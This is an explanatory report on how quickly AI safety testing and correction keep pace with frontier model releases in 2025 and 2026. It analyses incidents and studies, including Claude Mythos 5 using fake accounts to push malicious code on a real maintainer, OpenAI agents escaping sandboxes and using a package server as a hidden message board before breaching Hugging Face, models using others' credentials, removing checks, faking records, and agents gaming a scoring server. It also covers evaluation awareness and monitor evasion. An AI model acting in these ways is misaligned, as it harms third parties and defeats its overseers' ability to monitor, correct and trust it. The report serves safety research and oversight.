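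It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or because the models detected the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

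More realistic tests would help, but they take time to build and may not work on later models. OpenAI found that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models could look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Testers may therefore have to rebuild their environments for every generation.

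### Less visible reasoning

Testers learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal why the model did something, which may be impossible to tell from the action alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers also use models to monitor other models' reasoning and actions.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to forecast how this kind of oversight might weaken. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

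In one experiment, AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would not detect any of this work. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about six.

Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated escapes from weakly secured test environments, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The researchers told the models to do these things, so the results show what models can do, not how often they would do it unprompted.

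Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Testers work more slowly when they can see less of a model's reasoning. If the visible reasoning no longer explains an action, they have to repeat the scenario with small changes until they can tell what caused it, or use interpretability tools, which only the developer can run on a closed model.

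### Harder and costlier benchmarks

Models have also outgrown many of the tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in AISI's main set of hacking problems would take a human expert 12 hours, too short to find where the best models start to fail. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models fairly. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newest models benefit most from a higher token limit. AISI has experimented with up to 100 million tokens, so measuring what a model can do may take 40 times as much computing per attempt as the standard test.

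Writing harder problems can cost even more. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to make a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. If it used published flaws instead, the answers could already be in a model's training data.

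Dangerous tests also need better security. AISI paused its highest-risk tests in August 2026 after AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking evaluations. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. Around 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 during the pause.

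### Reviewing a company's safety argument

Outsiders can also review a company's argument that its models are safe, which needs less access to the models themselves but takes longer. METR has published three such reviews of Anthropic in 2026:

| Anthropic's argument | METR's review | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| Risk from automated research, February | 8 May | At least 69 days |
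| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, 14 August | 20 October | 67 days |

For the first review, METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and also reviewed a revised version. In the second, METR (2026) examined the risk that Opus 4.6 or weaker models could automate AI research. That review came out when Opus 4.6 was three months old and Anthropic had already introduced the much stronger Mythos Preview.

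In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as of 15 July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic's low risk rating was right, but it was much less satisfied with the reasoning. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples,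 withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also describes the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

If a low rating depends on limited capabilities, each stronger model weakens the case for it. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report describes. That is 0.7 generations if a generation takes 130 days, but 1.5 if it takes 63 days, the time in which Anthropic's internal models have recently gained five points. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had finished training at least one newer model.

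Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on older models, citing experience with earlier Claude models as a reason to think that the covered ones have no severe hidden misalignment. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Both become more of a problem when each new model is much stronger than the last.

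### Testing during training

Some evaluators think safety work should stop concentrating on the last weeks before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. In July, OpenAI models breached the software platform Hugging Face during a safety test, which supports this view. So does a November letter to the British prime minister in which, Inc. Russia reports, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

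Testing throughout development would also give evaluators more time. A tester who has worked with several training versions of a model needs to check only what changed in the last one. AISI once described testing at intervals over a model's whole life as more sophisticated than testing before and after launch.

METR has tried assessing AI on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on launches. It assessed AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary. On such a schedule, more releases don't require more assessments, and the assessments can include models that never go on sale. Publishing the results still took until 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended.

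Developers are also automating much of the work. OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI auditors that have a large computing budget to search for failures. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. But the auditors' success depends on how much access and computing they have, and their findings do not show how common a failure is in ordinary use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes. OpenAI therefore still needs fixed tests and monitoring.

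Automation works best where people can check the results. When an automated auditor catches a model faking records, a person can read the transcript and confirm the failure in minutes. A result of no problems is harder to check, because the model may have behaved well, it may have recognised the test, or the auditor may have failed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems that tested them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

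Outside testers also need the company's permission to test a model during training. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He also attributes the short testing windows and usage caps to voluntary access. Earlier access would require companies to share models that are unfinished and more commercially sensitive than those they now share a week before launch.

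## How quickly the failures of 2025 and 2026 were corrected

Some failures are discovered only after a model's release or during a test. For three incidents in 2025 and 2026, the organisations involved have published enough dates to trace each correction. They contained each problem within about a day of recognising how serious it was. In one case, however, it took weeks to recognise the seriousness and months to produce a better-behaved model.

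A failure can be corrected in four ways:

- A rollback withdraws a model and puts an older version back into service.
- A patch changes what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, filters or network access, but not the model itself.
- Retraining produces a new version that behaves better.
- Understanding means knowing the cause well enough to predict where else the failure will appear.

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Breach of Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
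|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | From 24 April 2025 | Unauthorised messages from 12 May 2026, breach from 10 to 13 July | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Detection | 27 April | First signs in late May, full extent from 19 July | 28 July |
| First containment | 27 April | 5 July (failed), then 20 July | 28 July |
| Correction in a later model | Planned, no date given | Under way in August | Partial in Mythos 5.1 (1 September), larger in Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
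| Detailed public account | 2 May | 26 August | 4 August and 23 October |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, the company could see the problem in user feedback and its own monitoring. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took five days from the start of the rollout, or 0.04 of a 130-day generation.

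OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off before the launch. But the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

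Eight days after the rollout began, OpenAI published an early explanation. It said that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It probably helped that the company knew what it had changed and had an unaffected version for comparison.

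OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its launch process, committed to treating personality problems as a reason to block a launch, and planned changes to training. But the rollback had only restored an older model, and the May account gives no date for a corrected one.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

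The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. Other agents found the note and left their own, and they began using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both the messages and the internet access around then, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how significant the messages were.

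On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

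The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July, contained the activity and announced its involvement the next day.

Containment took one day from the alert of 19 July, but 55 days, or 0.4 generations, from 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet. Little of that delay was spent on research, because OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It used AI monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The tools available in July might not have done as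 well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

OpenAI also built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A company can extend existing protections much faster than it can invent new ones, so this part of the safety lag could shrink even as releases speed up.

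The causes in the model were harder to remove. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The July patch removed the board but did not change the agents' habits or the unsolved tasks.

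OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. For later models, it is expanding training that rewards stopping safely when a task is broken, and building training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. By late August it had used many of its advances in alignment training in its next generation of models.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August, alongside a separate 91-page analysis by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a month later OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for a second time.

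### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

An incident at AISI in July 2026 was easier to contain. Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to be solving a hacking challenge on a simulated network, used fake accounts to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

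AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, but Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so this was not an isolated result.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, as was normal in its tests. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, so the behaviour could go on for up to three days. It needed about nine more weeks to build an environment in which most testing could resume.

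Some of the task instructions were misconfigured, which made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

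AISI's researchers spent the next three months investigating the model's behaviour in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it agreed, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

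### A failure found months later

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during its own hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic initially said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

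Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing its task.

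In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic found the records only while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The failure had gone unnoticed for at least six months, or 1.4 generations. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and two of those had also been involved in incidents.

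### The fall from 39% to 3%

Anthropic's tests of later models are the strongest sign that safety work can catch up quickly. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by leaving the sandbox, according to Help Net Security.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
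| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In about five months, or 1.2 generations, the rate fell by 92%. The newer model was also better at hacking, the capability that makes this behaviour dangerous. Mozilla, which uses Claude to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results.

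Siren, a similar Anthropic evaluation, found the same pattern. Oscar O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani published it on 24 November, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). They built 26 sandboxes, each with an easy-to-find error, and gave six models routine maintenance tasks. Siren counts misuse only when no reasonable reading of the task would allow the model's action, so its rates are lower: 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four newest models.

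Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 are an imperfect comparison because they belong to different product lines and differ in ability. But the difference between lines explains little of the fall, because Mythos 5.2, which is in the same line as Mythos 5, scored about the same as Opus 5.5.

A more serious objection is that the models may suspect they are being tested. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models mentioned a possible test in 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones.

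A rough calculation shows that the suspicion models express about being tested cannot explain most of the improvement. If models always behaved well when they suspected a test, all of Mythos 5's misuse would come from the 64% to 71% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and its misuse rate in those would be 36% to 40%. A newer model that differed only in suspecting a test 67% of the time would still misuse what it found in 12% to 13% of all scenarios, but the actual figure is at most 1.6%.

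The newer models' caution might still come from suspicion that they don't express, since interpretability work has found models that recognise tests without mentioning them. Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training helped, but a model could also learn during training to recognise this kind of trap. O'Rahilly and Kaviani do not know whether training or suspicion explains the caution. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the same question about the July incident.

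### Corrected behaviour and unknown causes

Even if the improvement is real, it may be limited to what the tests measure. The newest models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found.

Anthropic got a less reassuring result when it recreated the kind of hacking test in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well the result predicts behaviour in real systems.

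The company also searched its training data and models, back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training did not seem to reward them directly. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept separate, which may explain part of the improvement in recent models.

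Retraining can therefore work before anyone understands the cause, but the company cannot predict which new situations will bring the behaviour back. In June, weeks before it disclosed the first incidents, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos 5's misalignment as "very low". Its tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real. It has since added such a test, but that only helps with a failure it has already seen.

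A patch can also fail when the problem it targets is poorly understood. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

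Simple instructions, by contrast, helped a lot in Siren. When the researchers described the sandbox and gave six rules about what was off limits, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest models then left it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left it in almost a quarter. The instructions therefore worked best on models whose behaviour had already improved.

### How long each correction takes

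The table compares the times with a generation of 130 days.

| Correction | Example | Time | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | GPT-4o, from the start of the rollout | 5 days | 0.04 |
| Patch | System prompt for GPT-4o, from the start of the rollout | 3 days | 0.02 |
| Patch | AISI's new test environment, from 28 July to about 1 October | 65 days | 0.5 |
| Retraining | From AISI's incident to Mythos 5.2 | 104 days | 0.8 |
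| Understanding | Why newer Claude models behave better, from AISI's incident to 24 November | 119 days, unfinished | Over 0.9 |

All the completed corrections took less than one generation. But at Anthropic's internal pace of one generation every 63 days, a 104-day correction takes 1.7 generations.

The retraining figure is also uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic knows when the work began. Mythos 5.1 came out only 35 days after AISI's incident and did better than Mythos 5. Much of its training had probably finished before the incident, so some of the improvement may have come from earlier alignment work.

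### When rollback stops working

Rollback was the best option for GPT-4o because the previous version lacked the new fault and was still good enough to use. Users lost very little by going back, since OpenAI's regular updates to GPT-4o mostly changed its personality and helpfulness, and the three versions from 2024 scored within a point of one another on Epoch's index.

A company loses more by going back to an older model when the new one is much more capable. Suppose a new model scores five index points higher than the last but has a fault that the company notices only after six months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models will have gained another seven points by then. Going back to the previous model would leave the company 12 points behind the frontier, about as much as a major new version usually adds. Customers may have built products that the older model cannot run,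 and competitors will be selling something much better.

A company that goes back to an older model may find the same fault there. The incidents in Anthropic's testing involved an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so going back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.7 would not have solved the problem.

A partial rollback can disrupt users less. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic has an older model answer instead (Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology). Users keep the newest model for everything else. But this too works only if the older model is good enough for legitimate work in those fields, and it becomes a worse substitute with each new generation.

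OpenAI had never released its research prototype, so it could withdraw it without affecting customers. For a model that people depend on, the company may have to rely on patches until a retrained version is ready. Those patches would have to keep working for months, but OpenAI's repair of its package server in July 2026 failed the day after testing resumed.

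## Experiments on whether AI can speed up safety research

Anthropic took 104 days after AISI's July incident to produce a model that behaved much better. If AI agents could do most of the research behind such a correction, the safety lag might shrink as fast as the interval between releases, and safety work could keep catching up. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by giving agents real alignment research problems. When a computer could score every attempt, the agents found good methods within days. They were less reliable when nobody could specify in advance what a good answer looked like.

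### Nine agents and one score

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI more capable than they are. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported giving this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

The weak teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labelled the training examples, making some mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

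PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If w were 60% and c were 80%, a student with 75% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour per agent.

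Each agent had its own sandbox, a forum for sharing results, a store for code and a server that scored its predictions. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. A fixed workflow also hurt the agents' performance, because it stopped them from running a small experiment before committing to a large one.

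Most of the resulting methods were simple, but the researchers described a few as alien, meaning people would probably not have thought of them. One of these, which scored 0.75, checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the examples, then trained on the best-fitting half.

The comparison favors the agents because the two human researchers were tuning existing methods and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The result is stronger evidence that many inexpensive attempts can solve a well-defined problem than that the agents had better ideas.

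### Cheating and transfer

The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent ignored the teacher after finding that the most common answer was usually right. On programming questions, where the task was to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code to get the answer. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks.

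The researchers then tested the two best-performing methods on new tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. This method relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's usual training system, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The company's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up says it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The researchers think they may have extracted the model's preferences too crudely. One trial of one method is weak evidence either way, but the study has no example of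 an agent's discovery improving a commercial model.

### Repairing known failures

A follow-up from August more closely resembled the work done after an incident. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

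For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score was closed by the new training. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

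The agents' best method for each of the ten faults improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method did better, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards.

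In the August study, starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that build benchmarks, found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The results probably differ because people had already decided what to measure in the August study, while an agent designing a benchmark has to decide that itself.

Chen and colleagues also tried using a current model to help align a stronger successor, the arrangement that matters most for catching up. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on Epoch's index. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment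 training.

Sixty hours is about 2% of a 130-day generation. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the agent was optimising for the same ten faults that the audit measured. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The speed depended on short experiments. Some failures appear only after a model has worked for days, as in AISI's July test. If each attempt took three days to evaluate, five agents each working on one attempt at a time would need 90 days to complete 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect such delays to make alignment research improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

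### Choosing which experiment to run

When experiments are slow or expensive, choosing the right ones matters more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements the experiments. The benchmark's eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

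The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert's attempt took 40 hours and the model's took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

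This multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, while their lead in quality has grown slowly.

The researchers labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Human submissions had none either, so the tasks may not call for invention. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clearer weakness in handling chance. It rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, whereas the strongest human attempts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

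TasteVal's tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. On a version of four tasks without that score, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the human baseline still came from the easier version with the score. But the result fits the weak-to-strong study, where the agents' success also depended on a score.

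### Automated auditing

Finding an unknown fault is harder to score than repairing a known one, so researchers plant a fault in a model, as Anthropic did with Haiku 3.5, and check whether an AI auditor finds it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such auditors. One investigated a model with a secret goal and identified the goal in 13% of attempts. Working alone, it often settled on an early guess and stopped considering others. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Three of four human teams had succeeded at the same challenge.

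The second auditor wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. They also trained the models not to confess. An auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

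Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The hardest models had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved the auditor's success rate on these models by more than 2.1 points, and most lowered it. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one might do better, though real faults may still be harder to find than planted ones.

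### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof about software is one of the easiest safety results to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects invalid ones and the model has to try again.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this on a large scale in October 2026. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Earlier work of this kind was very slow. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating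 system, took 20 person-years.

Proofs like these could help secure the software that confines AI agents. People still have to decide which property to prove, and the chip library's proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. Nobody has a way to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a statement a computer could prove.

### Safety tasks without a reliable score

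*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people also misjudge in consistent ways. The experiments so far have mostly covered tasks that are easier to supervise.

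| Safety task | What can check the result | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a property of some software | A proof checker | Choose the property |
| Improve weak-to-strong supervision | Known correct labels | Catch cheating and test the method elsewhere |
| Reduce a known fault | Benchmarks and simulated audits | Decide what the tests should measure |
| Find a planted fault | The researchers' record of what they planted | Judge whether real faults would look similar |
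| Find an unknown fault | A transcript can confirm a fault, but not its absence | Review the transcripts and decide when to stop looking |
| Decide whether a model is safe to use | No direct check before the model is in use | Weigh all the evidence |

The last task is the hardest because the evidence is indirect and its errors may be correlated. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of all ten being wrong is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions.

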